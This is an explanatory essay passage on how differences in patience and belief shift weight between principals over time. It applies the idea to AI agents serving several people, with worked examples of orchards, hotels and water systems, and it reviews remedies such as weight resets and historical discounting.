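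The division is stable. If Alma had 80 crates, her discount rate would be 4.2% and Ben's 3.8%. He would be more patient for the time being, so weight would move back towards him. If she had 70, weight would move towards her. The founding bargain affects how long they take to reach this division, but not the division itself.

For both parties to keep a share, the effect must be strong enough that the naturally patient one is less patient when it has everything than the other is when it has nothing. In this example, each crate must add more than 0.02 points. If each added only 0.01 points, Alma's rate would be 2% even with the whole crop, still below the 3% that Ben would have with nothing, and he would lose his share.

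If wealth makes people more patient instead, an even split between two similar owners would be unstable, because whoever got slightly ahead would become more patient and increase their lead. The evidence does not settle whether wealth makes people more or less patient. Epper and colleagues found that more patient people in Denmark tend to be wealthier. This could be because patient people save more, even if getting richer makes each person less patient, so the finding does not necessarily contradict Lucas and Stokey's condition.

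Long-run growth is a further problem because, if discount rates rise with the number of crates consumed, they keep rising for as long as the crop grows. With 1,000 crates a year, Alma and Ben would settle at 525 and 475, and both would discount the future at 22% a year. The condition is easier to believe if impatience depends on how rich a party is compared with others, or if the total crop has a ceiling.

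## What the shift means for an AI agent with several principals

In the orchard, a party that loses weight still gets some fruit, because a planner can divide a crop in any proportion. But an AI agent that serves several people may have to pick a single action that affects them all. Their weights shift as they do in the orchard, but the outcome can change abruptly.

Suppose Anna and Bruno, with discount factors of 0.99 and 0.95 and initial weights of 0.1 and 0.9, employ an agent to choose the date of a yearly harvest festival. Each gets one unit of satisfaction whenever the festival falls on their preferred day. The agent picks Bruno's day every year up to year 53 and Anna's day every year after that. If they were dividing fruit and had logarithmic utility, Bruno would still get about 13 crates in year 100. The agent wouldn't toss a weighted coin to make the change more gradual, because the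 weighted sum of their satisfaction is highest when the person with more weight gets their day for certain.

### One agent with several sets of rewards

One year's festival doesn't affect the next, but many actions change what an agent can do later. Computer scientists usually model such problems as a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, the actions available in each state, and the probabilities of moving from one state to another after each action. In *Social Welfare under Heterogeneous Time Preferences* (2026), Bahmani, Paul and colleagues give each principal its own discount factor and its own reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each state. Their agent maximises the sum of the principals' expected discounted rewards.

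The sum has no explicit weights, but multiplying all of one principal's rewards by a constant has the same effect as changing that principal's initial weight. Principals with the same discount factor count as a single principal whose rewards are the sum of theirs.

When all the principals have the same discount factor, the agent can follow a best policy by looking only at the current state. Bahmani and colleagues show that when the factors differ, the agent must also know how many steps have passed, even if the principals all receive identical rewards.

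### When to renovate a hotel

The main example is a hotel with two owners, Alice and Bob. Alice's annual discount factor is 2/3 and Bob's is 1/3. The hotel now earns each of them $3 million a year. Renovating would cost them $1 million each in the year of the work and raise each owner's earnings to $6 million a year from then on.

Renovating immediately is worth $11 million to Alice and never renovating is worth $9 million, so she wants to renovate immediately. Bob values the same options at $2 million and $4.5 million, so he never wants to renovate.

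Suppose the agent puts off the work for one year. Alice gets 3 now and a renovation worth 11 to her a year later, for a total of 3 + (2/3 × 11), or 10⅓. The delay lowers her total by 2/3. Bob gets 3 + (1/3 × 2), or 3⅔, so he gains 5/3. These values are discounted to the date of the choice. To compare delays at different dates, the agent discounts them further, back to year 0.

| Year in which the agent considers waiting | Alice's loss | Bob's gain | Effect on the sum |
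|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.667 | 1.667 | +1.000 |
| 1 | 0.444 | 0.556 | +0.111 |
| 2 | 0.296 | 0.185 | −0.111 |

The agent therefore waits in years 0 and 1 and renovates in year 2. The owners' values sum to 14.11, compared with 13 for renovating immediately and 13.5 for never renovating. Alice gets 9.89 and Bob gets 4.22, so each does better than if the other had decided alone.

In year 1 Alice has two thirds of the effective weight, but the agent still does what Bob wants because he has more at stake. His gain from waiting starts at 2.5 times her loss, and that ratio halves every year, dropping below 1 in year 2.

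An agent that couldn't count the years would have to behave the same way every year until it renovated. It would do best by choosing at random. If it waited with a probability of three quarters each year, the expected sum would be about 13.67. (Bahmani and colleagues report this value but print the probability as one quarter.)

### Why the most patient principal eventually decides

In the general case, the agent first works out its long-run policy. It finds the actions that would be best in each state if the most patient principal were the only one. If several are equally good for her, it keeps those that are best for the next most patient principal, and so on.

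The agent then considers every other action and calculates what each principal would gain or lose if it took that action once and then returned to the long-run policy. The most patient principal cannot gain from such a departure, since the policy is already best for her. If she would lose, the others' gains may still outweigh her loss at first. But discounting shrinks their gains faster than her loss, so from some step onwards the departure lowers the sum. An MDP with finitely many states and actions has finitely many such departures, so after some step none of them is worthwhile.

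For two principals, that step is at most

κ = ln(gain/loss) / ln(β₁/β₂), rounded up,

where β₁ is the higher discount factor, and the gain and loss are those of the departure with the highest ratio of gain to loss. This is the formula for the crossover date, with the ratio of what the principals have at stake in place of the ratio of their initial weights. In the hotel it gives ln 2.5/ln 2, or about 1.3, which rounds up to 2.

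Higher stakes delay the change only slightly. With discount factors of 0.99 and 0.95, even an action that benefits the less patient principal a million times as much as it harms the other stops being worthwhile after 335 steps.

However, the less patient principals can keep some influence forever over choices where the most patient principal is indifferent between the options. If Alice, the most patient, cares about the building but not about the restaurant's menu, Bob can choose the menu for as long as the hotel exists. If Alice had even a very slight preference about the menu, it would eventually prevail.

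The argument also requires the stakes to stay within fixed limits, as they do in an MDP with a finite number of states and fixed rewards. If Bruno's stakes kept growing more than about 4.2% a year faster than Anna's, he could keep getting his way indefinitely, despite her greater patience. Bahmani and colleagues don't consider this case, but it follows from the same comparison and resembles the effect of growth in markets.

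### The cost of finding the best policy

Bahmani and colleagues prove that a computer can find a best policy in polynomial time if the discount factors aren't too close together. The number of calculations then grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. But finding the best policy for an agent that doesn't count steps is NP-hard, so probably no method can do it quickly in every case. Such an agent also serves its principals less well.

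The discount factors have to be well separated because κ grows as they converge. In one example, factors of 10/19 and 11/21 (about 0.526 and 0.524) require the agent to plan 762 steps ahead before it can switch to the long-run policy. With factors of 100/199 and 101/201, which differ by only 0.000025, it has to plan 120,324 steps ahead.

Bahmani and colleagues tested the method on randomly generated MDPs, using an ordinary desktop computer. With two principals and 30 states, it took about 0.3 seconds when one discount factor was 1.32 times the other, and about 0.01 seconds when it was 16 times the other. In economic terms, a ratio of 1.32 is a wide gap, such as that between yearly factors of 0.99 and 0.75, although they describe it as almost identical patience.

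### Updating the weights at every step

An agent can also track the principals' current weights instead of counting steps. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) derives a rule in which the agent multiplies each principal's weight by that principal's discount factor after every step. This is the same rule as in the orchard, but without dividing by the average discount factor, which is unnecessary because only the ratios between the weights matter.

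His example concerns a single person who divides time between work and play, but the two objectives could equally belong to two principals. Each period of play is worth 0.5 and has a discount factor of 0.5. Each period of work is worth 0.3 and has a discount factor of 0.9. The possible plans include:

| Plan | Total value at the start |
|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 |
| Always work | 3.00 |
| Play once, then always work | 3.20 |
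| Play twice, then always work | 3.18 |

The best of these plans is to play once and then work for ever. But if the agent gives both objectives equal weight again in the second period, it faces the same choice and plays again. It does the same in every later period, so it ends up with the worst plan in the table.

Under Pitis's rule, play has a weight of 0.5 and work has a weight of 0.9 after one period. Working from then on is worth 0.9 × 3, or 2.70. Playing once more before starting work is worth (0.5 × 0.5) + (0.9 × 0.9 × 3), or 2.68, so the agent starts work as planned. In the hotel example, an agent that returned to equal weights every year would never renovate.

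Pitis also proves that an agent can't avoid this problem by using combined rewards that depend only on the current state and action. When discount factors differ, no such rewards can satisfy three requirements at once: the combined preferences must obey the standard axioms for choice under risk, the agent must be indifferent whenever all its principals are, and it must not change its mind merely because time has passed. The agent can meet all three by storing one extra number for each principal to track that principal's weight.

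This approach also works when a principal's discount factor depends on the state or the action. The weights then depend on the path the agent has taken, so a step counter isn't enough to track them.

### Weight for principals who predict well

Differences in belief, like differences in patience, can shift an agent's priorities. Critch and Russell prove that when principals have different beliefs, an efficient agent must judge each principal's prospects by that principal's own beliefs and give more weight over time to principals whose beliefs better predicted what the agent has observed.

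In their example, a robot divides a cake between two people. One is 90% sure the cake will be red, and the other is 90% sure it will be green. Each values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0. If the robot gives the whole cake to the person who was right, each expects 0.9 × 30, or 27. Splitting it gives each only 20. But a robot that looks at the cake and then applies fixed equal weights will split it, because 20 + 20 is more than 30. To give the whole cake to the person who was right, it has to weight the two people by the probabilities they gave to the colour it saw. If the cake is red, the weights are 0.9 and 0.1, so giving it all to the first person is worth 27 and splitting it is worth 20.

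Principals with shared beliefs receive fixed weights. This doesn't contradict Pitis's rule, because the weights apply to each principal's total discounted utility, not to influence over a particular step.

An agent whose principals differ in both patience and beliefs therefore weights each one by the product of initial weight, accumulated discounting and predictive success, as a market does. Differences in belief could shift the weights much faster than differences in patience. Suppose an agent watches tosses of a fair coin, and one of its two principals knows the coin is fair while the other insists, as David did, that heads has a probability of 60%. After 100 tosses, half of them heads, the accurate principal's weight has grown 7.7-fold relative to the other's. With discount factors of 0.99 and 0.95 a year, patience takes about 50 years to have the same effect. A software agent might make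 100 observations in a few minutes. As in a market, the shift is much slower if the mistaken principal learns.

*Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017), an earlier version of this work, concludes that the principals must accept such shifts or miss out on bets they would all welcome. It leaves open whether they would report their beliefs and utilities honestly.

Discount factors raise the same problem. In the festival example, Bruno could claim a factor of 0.995, and the agent would choose his day forever. He would lose nothing by lying, because one year's date doesn't affect the next. Anna would then have a reason to exaggerate too. When decisions are linked over time, exaggerating your patience can leave you worse off. If Bob pretended to be as patient as Alice, the agent would renovate the hotel immediately, and Bob would get 2 instead of 4.22.

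### Steps and calendar time

Nobody appears to have demonstrated a shift of control toward the most patient party in a deployed system. Bahmani and colleagues tested their method only on artificial problems, and Pitis used small numerical examples. Critch and Russell's result is a mathematical theorem, and the shared office assistants and household robots they described were ideas for future products. AI agents today generally take instructions in words and have no explicit discount factor for each user. Any claim about how the shift would affect real agents is therefore an inference from the formulas.

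The formulas measure time in steps, which can be any length. If Anna and Bruno's discount factors apply to each step, her weight overtakes his within 54 steps. At one step a minute, that takes less than an hour. If the factors apply to each year instead, it takes about 53 years, or 28 million one-minute steps. Entering a yearly discount factor in software that applies it at every one-minute step would make the shift happen about half a million times faster.

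Engineers could easily make this mistake or a similar one. Pitis notes that several researchers treat discounting as a technical aid to training rather than a description of what anyone wants. Discount factors chosen to aid training would still shift weight between principals if an agent used them in this way. Running the agent on faster hardware would then make the shift happen faster in calendar time, even though no principal's patience had changed.

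If an engineer avoids these errors and the agent works on one task for 16 hours, Anna and Bruno's yearly factors change the ratio of their weights by less than 0.01%. The table shows the effect over longer periods for two principals who start with equal weights.

| Length of the agent's work | Growth in the patient principal's relative weight | Her share at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 16 hours | 0.0075% | 50.0% |
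| 30 days | 0.34% | 50.1% |
| 1 year | 4.2% | 51.0% |
| 10 years | 51% | 60.2% |
| 50 years | 686% | 88.7% |

Even if their discount rates differed by 50 percentage points a year, the ratio would change by only about 0.09% in 16 hours. A shift that small could affect a decision only if the options were almost exactly tied.

Estimates of how long a task AI agents can handle vary widely. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, uses a measure called the time horizon, which *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines as the length of task, in human expert time, that an agent is predicted to complete with a given reliability, such as 50%. The full title of METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that these abilities "are getting harder to measure". The update included new tasks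 that would take people far longer than those in the original set, as Newsroom America (2026) reported in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, and models remained weaker at tasks that require judgment than at coding.

ErnestScribbler (2026) found in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that errors in the human completion times could make METR's time horizons 2.3 times too long or too short, but that their doubling rate is robust. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the benchmark greatly overstates the length of research task that agents can handle in practice. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), its agents worked alone in October to complete an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a human two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours.

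These disagreements hardly matter for the balance between patient and impatient principals. Even if the horizon is wrong by a factor of ten or a hundred, it is still short compared with the decades it takes for yearly discount factors to have a large effect. The horizon also measures how long a person would need, not how long the agent runs, and an agent may finish a year of human work in days.

### Long mandates and irreversible actions

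Patience matters much more when an agent has a standing mandate, such as managing an endowment or a water system for decades. The agent may do this work as thousands of short tasks. The shift builds up if the agent carries the principals' weights over from each task to the next, but not if it resets them to their initial values each time.

Suppose an agent runs a water system for two towns with equal initial weights and yearly discount factors of 0.99 and 0.95. Each year it can replace some pipes, which lowers each town's satisfaction by one unit that year and raises it by 1.5 units 20 years later. At its own discount factor, the patient town gains 0.23 units from each replacement, and the impatient town loses 0.46. The agent replaces nothing for the first 18 years, then replaces pipes every year. The towns' preferences stay the same throughout, and they always receive equal benefits.

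Over such a long period, the towns might well intervene. Critch and Russell leave for future work the case where principals keep some control over the agent after creating it.

Patience can strongly affect some decisions immediately, even under a short mandate. Suppose that in year 0, when Anna's weight is 0.1 and Bruno's is 0.9, an action would give Bruno one unit of satisfaction at once and harm Anna from the following year. If the harm lasts a single year, the agent rejects the action only if the harm exceeds about 9.1 units. If the harm is permanent, about 0.09 units a year is enough, because Anna discounts later years only slightly. The agent therefore protects her from lasting harm long before the crossover date.

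An irreversible decision can also favour the impatient principal. If the hotel's owners had to decide in year 0 either to renovate at once or never to renovate, the agent would choose never, which scores 13.5 against 13 for renovating. Bob would get his way permanently, although Alice would have had more weight than him in every later year. The initial weights only delay the patient principal's control if the agent can revisit the decision, but they may settle an irreversible one, and the principals will then have no chance to correct a wrongly entered discount factor.

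## Whether the parties should accept the shift

In year 100 of the orchard plan, Anna gets 87 crates and Bruno gets 13. At that point, Bruno values the rest of the plan as much as a steady 6 crates a year, while Anna values it as much as a steady 97. Without the deal, he would still be getting 64 crates a year from his own trees. Whether he has a fair complaint depends on how far his agreement in year 0 should bind him.

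### The case for accepting it

Bruno agreed to the plan, and at the signing he preferred it to having no deal. For the first 39 years he ate more than his own trees produced, which was possible only because Anna expected to be repaid. Like Bruno, a borrower who has spent a loan would prefer not to repay it, but few people think that repayment wrongs him.

A right to reopen the deal would therefore hurt Bruno too. If Anna knew that he could demand his old share back in year 40, she would not give up fruit in the first 39 years. And because the plan is efficient, any guarantee of later influence for Bruno must leave at least one of them worse off by their own valuation in year 0. Either Anna gives up late crates for nothing, or Bruno gives up early crates in exchange for them. Someone who objects to the shift on Bruno's behalf is asking for protection that he didn't think was worth giving up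 early crates for.

Blocking the shift inside a joint plan may also do little good, because a patient party can gain control simply by saving. Trammell (2024), in *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity*, models two funders who pay for the same public good and have no joint plan. Each has a fixed budget, invests whatever it hasn't yet spent, and benefits from the total spending no matter who pays. In the equilibrium he treats as the baseline, the impatient funder pays for everything until its money runs out, and the patient funder pays for everything afterwards.

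Suppose Anna and Bruno each set aside the same sum for a public park and have logarithmic utility. By Trammell's formulas, Bruno spends his whole budget in about 23 years, and Anna decides all the spending from then on. Bruno has an advantage, though, because he can spend quickly knowing that she will take over. If they both had to commit to a spending schedule at the start, his money would last about 35 years.

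This outcome is inefficient, but Trammell proves that the funders can sustain any feasible outcome that both prefer to it, because each can threaten to go back to acting alone. So parties who differ in patience can sometimes keep to a shared plan without binding themselves permanently. That wouldn't work in the orchard, because Bruno would gain by leaving with his trees once he had eaten the early fruit.

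Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, argue that saving could concentrate control much further if machines come to do all the work. At present, extra capital lowers the return on capital and raises wages, which limits inequality. Full automation would end this effect, and nearly everything would eventually belong to whichever wealthy families saved the most and invested for the highest long-run returns. However, Trammell notes in *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* that people may still want human performers at a concert even if robots can play just as well, so workers might keep some of the income. Trammell and Patel consider the concentration of wealth a problem and see a steep global tax on capital as essentially the only way to prevent it. The shift is hard to stop because a patient party can take over without anyone's consent, but this does not show that the shift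 is fair.

### People who never agreed

Consent is a much weaker argument if the plan outlives the people who signed it. By year 100, the person receiving Bruno's 13 crates may be a great-grandson who signed nothing and never ate the early fruit. Most people would not make him repay a loan that his great-grandfather spent.

The efficiency argument has the same gap, because it counts later generations only as far as the founders care about them. Farhi and Werning (2007), in *Inequality and social discounting*, model families whose needs vary in ways that the planner can't observe. When only the first generation's welfare counts, efficiency requires inequality to grow without bound while everyone's consumption goes to zero. When the planner also gives later generations some weight of their own, even a weight that shrinks towards zero, a family's consumption tends to move back towards the average.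 The working paper *Inequality, Social Discounting and Estate Taxation* adds that nobody is then trapped in misery. These results come from unobserved needs rather than differences in patience, so they don't carry over directly to Anna and Bruno, but they do show that a plan can be efficient for the founders and terrible for their descendants.

### Rule by the first date

Pitis has an objection that applies even if nobody dies. If an agent never changes its mind merely because time has passed, the preferences its principals held at the first step determine what it does at every later step. Economists call this a first-period dictatorship. Preferences change, and Pitis sees no good reason why people today should be stuck with what their ancestors wanted.

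An obvious fix is to give some weight to the preferences held at every date. But over an infinite future, those weights must shrink fast enough to have a finite total, so a finite run of early dates has nearly all the weight. If utilities are bounded, the preferences at those dates decide everything. Pitis considers this "finite prefix dictatorship" hardly better than following the first date's preferences alone. That seems too harsh for practical purposes. If each year had 0.1% less weight than the year before, the first 4,600 years or so would have 99% of the total, and a coalition that expected to last two centuries could treat its years almost equally.

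Another repair is to ignore time and pick the fixed policy with the best long-run average. In Pitis's example of work and play, that policy is to work from the start. Playing once before working would help the first planner and harm no later one, but the time-neutral policy rules it out. This illustrates a known conflict in which no rule over an infinite future can both treat all generations equally and accept every change that helps some of them and hurts none.

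### A planner more patient than anyone

*Social Discounting and Intergenerational Pareto* (Feng and Ke, 2018) works out what a planner who counts future generations must be like. In the model, each person lives for one period and cares, at a discount, about what happens later. A successor with the same tastes and discounting then replaces them. The planner has a constant discount factor, δ, and the same yearly utility function at every date.

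If a planner must use a single yearly discount factor and only has to respect the unanimous preferences of the people alive now, it has to copy one of them. For example, if Anna's yearly factor is 0.99 and Bruno's is 0.95, a planner who weights them equally discounts a one-year delay by the average, 0.97. It discounts a two-year delay by the average of their squared factors, which is 0.9413, but 0.97² is 0.9409, so no single yearly factor fits both delays.

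Feng and Ke instead ask the planner to respect preferences shared by everyone in every present and future generation, and to give each of those people some weight. The planner can do both, but if people's tastes differ, the planner's discount factor δ generally has to be higher than the most patient person's.

The proof is short when everyone discounts at a constant rate. Suppose Anna's tastes have a weight of λ in the planner's yearly utility. Seen from today, they must have a weight of δλ next year. The living Anna supplies 0.99λ of that weight through her own concern for next year. Her successor supplies the rest, which must be positive, so δ must exceed 0.99. Bruno's line only requires δ to exceed 0.95, so Anna's condition is the binding one. With more general discounting, the result requires a long enough horizon. If everyone had identical tastes and the horizon were finite, the planner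 would only need to be more patient than the least patient person.

Under this result, the planner invests even more for the future than Anna would. But the result also helps Bruno's line, because the planner weighs the two lines' tastes in the same proportions every year, so control never shifts. A plan can therefore be far-sighted without giving control to the most patient party. With δ at 0.995, Bruno's first successor gets a weight of 0.045 for each unit of the founding Bruno's weight, while Anna's first successor gets 0.005 for each unit of the founding Anna's. The planner has to add more for Bruno's line because its founder cared so little about his successors.

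This doesn't prove that the parties must keep their shares fixed. Feng and Ke assume constant proportions, so their result shows only that a planner who counts everybody can have them. The result also doesn't help a single long-lived Bruno unless his later selves count as separate parties, a reading Feng and Ke also discuss. Much of the dispute depends on that reading, because if Bruno in year 100 is the same party who ate the early fruit, he has little to complain about.

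### What guarantees and end dates cost

Even parties who find the shift unfair may not think preventing it is worth the loss. The table gives each owner's valuation in year 0 as a steady number of crates a year. Under repeated deals, the trees return to their original owners at the end of each term, and the owners then bargain again.

| Arrangement | Anna | Bruno | Bruno's crates in year 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
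| Original plan, for ever | 48.6 | 75.8 | 13 |
| Minimum of 20 crates for Bruno, at Anna's expense | 45.1 | 76.4 | 20 |
| Same minimum, with Bruno compensating Anna | 48.6 | 73.0 | 20 |
| New deal every 200 years | 46.4 | 73.3 | 11 |
| New deal every 50 years | 38.0 | 65.7 | 79 |
| No deal | 35.7 | 64.3 | 64 |

The guaranteed minimum first makes a difference in year 87. Anna values her loss from it at 3.5 crates a year, but Bruno values his gain at only 0.6 because he discounts those years so heavily. He would sell it back to her as soon as he got it, so it protects the later Bruno only if the founding agreement forbids the sale. If he had to give up some of his own crates to get it, he would start with 88 instead of 90 and end up 2.8 crates a year worse off than under the original plan.

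An end date hurts both Anna and Bruno. With a new deal every 50 years, each keeps less than a fifth of the gains from trade, because Anna won't lend fruit that Bruno has no time to repay. With terms of 200 years, they keep about four fifths of the gains, and nobody is bound forever by what the founders wanted. But Bruno still gets the smaller share for more than a century, so a long term addresses the objection about later generations better than the complaint of anyone alive near the end of a term.

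A government could also stop patient parties from accumulating so much by making them spend. American charitable foundations must pay out at least 5% of their assets every year, and a bill introduced in 2021 would have put similar requirements on donor-advised funds, which hold money that donors have earmarked for later giving. Trammell finds that as a patient funder's share of the total money for a cause falls towards zero, a spending minimum can be almost as bad for it as having its entire budget confiscated. The funder has to spend while impatient funders are already spending heavily, and it can't save enough for the later years when it thinks the money would do far more good. A cap on spending never harms an impatient funder this badly.

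### Resetting the weights, or letting the past fade

Pitis suggests letting each planner commit the agent for only N steps. The agent updates the weights as usual during those steps, then resets them to their initial values. He argues that the first planner loses very little this way. In his example, playing once and then working for 30 steps is worth more to that planner than the best fixed policy, whatever the agent does afterwards.

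But both discount factors in the example are 0.9 or less per step, so hardly any of the value lies beyond step 50. For Anna, about 60% of the value of a steady benefit comes after year 50. If the agent returned the weights to 0.1 and 0.9 every 50 years, Anna would value the plan at 21.2 crates a year, far below the 35.7 she gets with no deal, because she would have to make the early sacrifice again in every term. Bruno's valuation would rise to 81.3. To make Anna no worse off than under the table's 50-year deals, the agent would have to start each term with a weight of about 0.21 for her, which produces those same deals.

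Resetting the weights also makes the group change its mind. *Aggregating time preferences with decreasing impatience* (2016) describes Matthew Jackson and Leeat Yariv's finding that a group can reverse its ranking of two dated outcomes when both move by the same amount of time, even if no member would. Suppose Anna and Bruno have equal weight, and their agent can give each of them 1 unit of satisfaction in year 30 or 1.3 units in year 40. In year 0, the agent values the options at about 0.48 and 0.52, so it plans to wait. If it goes back to equal weights in year 30, the options are worth 1 and 0.98, so it takes the smaller benefit at once. In both years, Anna prefers to wait and Bruno prefers the earlier benefit.

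Pitis prefers a gentler method, which he calls historical discounting. When the initial weights are all 1, as in his example, the rule is

new weight = η × old weight × (own discount factor ÷ group's discount factor) + (1 − η) × initial weight

The number η lies between 0 and 1. At η = 1 the formula is his ordinary rule, under which the first planner stays in charge forever. At η = 0 every step starts afresh. In between, the influence of past planners fades gradually. If preferences have changed, the agent uses the current weights in the last term.

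He tests the rule on someone who at first likes to play constantly but, over ten steps, comes to prefer playing once every ten steps.

| η | What the agent does | Value to the first planner |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 0.30 | Plays for 5 steps, then every 10 steps | 2.635 |
| 0.50 | Plays for 3 steps, then every 10 steps | 2.932 |
| 0.90 | Plays once, works for 14 steps, then plays every 10 | 3.105 |
| 0.95 | Plays once, works for 23 steps, then plays every 10 | 3.163 |
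| 0.98 | Plays once, works for 50 steps, then plays every 10 | 3.198 |
| 1 | Plays once, then works for ever | 3.200 |

At η = 0.98, the first planner gives up less than 0.1% of the value, and the agent still eventually adopts the new preferences.

The orchard again shows how much this depends on steep discounting. Suppose the agent applies the rule to initial weights of 0.1 for Anna and 0.9 for Bruno, with η = 0.995 and a group discount factor of 0.99, the higher of the two parties' factors. Anna's weight stays at 0.1 and Bruno's falls to about 0.1, so they end up with half the crop each. Bruno would value this at 80.5 crates a year. Anna would value it at 33.3, so she would rather have no deal unless her initial weight were higher. Historical discounting can keep an impatient party from losing all its influence, but when the other party is very patient, that party gives up a lot.

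### When it pays to lie about patience

All these arrangements assume that the agent knows each party's discount factor. If it has to ask, the parties may lie, and how much they can gain by lying depends on how the agent scales their utilities.

Suppose the agent applies the weights of 0.1 and 0.9 directly to each owner's total discounted utility. As in the festival example, Bruno loses nothing by exaggerating his patience. He gets 90 crates in year 0 whatever discount factor he reports, and if he claims 0.99, he gets 90 every year. If Anna also exaggerates and both claim the highest factor the agent will accept, she still gets only 10 crates a year.

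Now suppose the agent multiplies each owner's total by 1 minus the reported factor, and uses weights of about 0.36 and 0.64 so that honest reports still lead to the original plan. A higher reported factor now gives Bruno less at the start and more later. If he claims 0.99, he gets 64 crates every year, which is no better than having no deal.

Bruno still gains from a smaller lie. He does best by claiming about 0.965, which raises his valuation from 75.8 to 77.7 crates a year and lowers Anna's from 48.6 to 44.2. By seeming less eager for early fruit, he gets it on better terms. Anna has the opposite incentive, to seem less patient than she is. Both are tempted to lie because each has a large influence on the terms. With logarithmic utility, a member with a tiny share of a large coalition would do best by telling the truth.

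The agent could also make lying expensive. The usual method, due to Theodore Groves, is to charge each party for the effect of its report on the others. *Network Intervention by Polling Strategic Agents* (2026) points out that this requires the planner to collect money after each report, which is often infeasible.

Watching what people do may be more practical. *The Limits of Manipulation within Personalized Incentive Policies* (2026) models a regulator who learns people's preferences from their choices over time instead of asking once. Someone who wants to pass for a different type must keep acting like that type. They are worse off from the start and benefit only as the regulator becomes convinced, so for some time they lose more than they gain. If the orchard's agent could see Bruno's other finances, Bruno would have to turn down a loan at 4% interest that he wants, because someone with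 a steady income and a discount factor of 0.99 would not want it.
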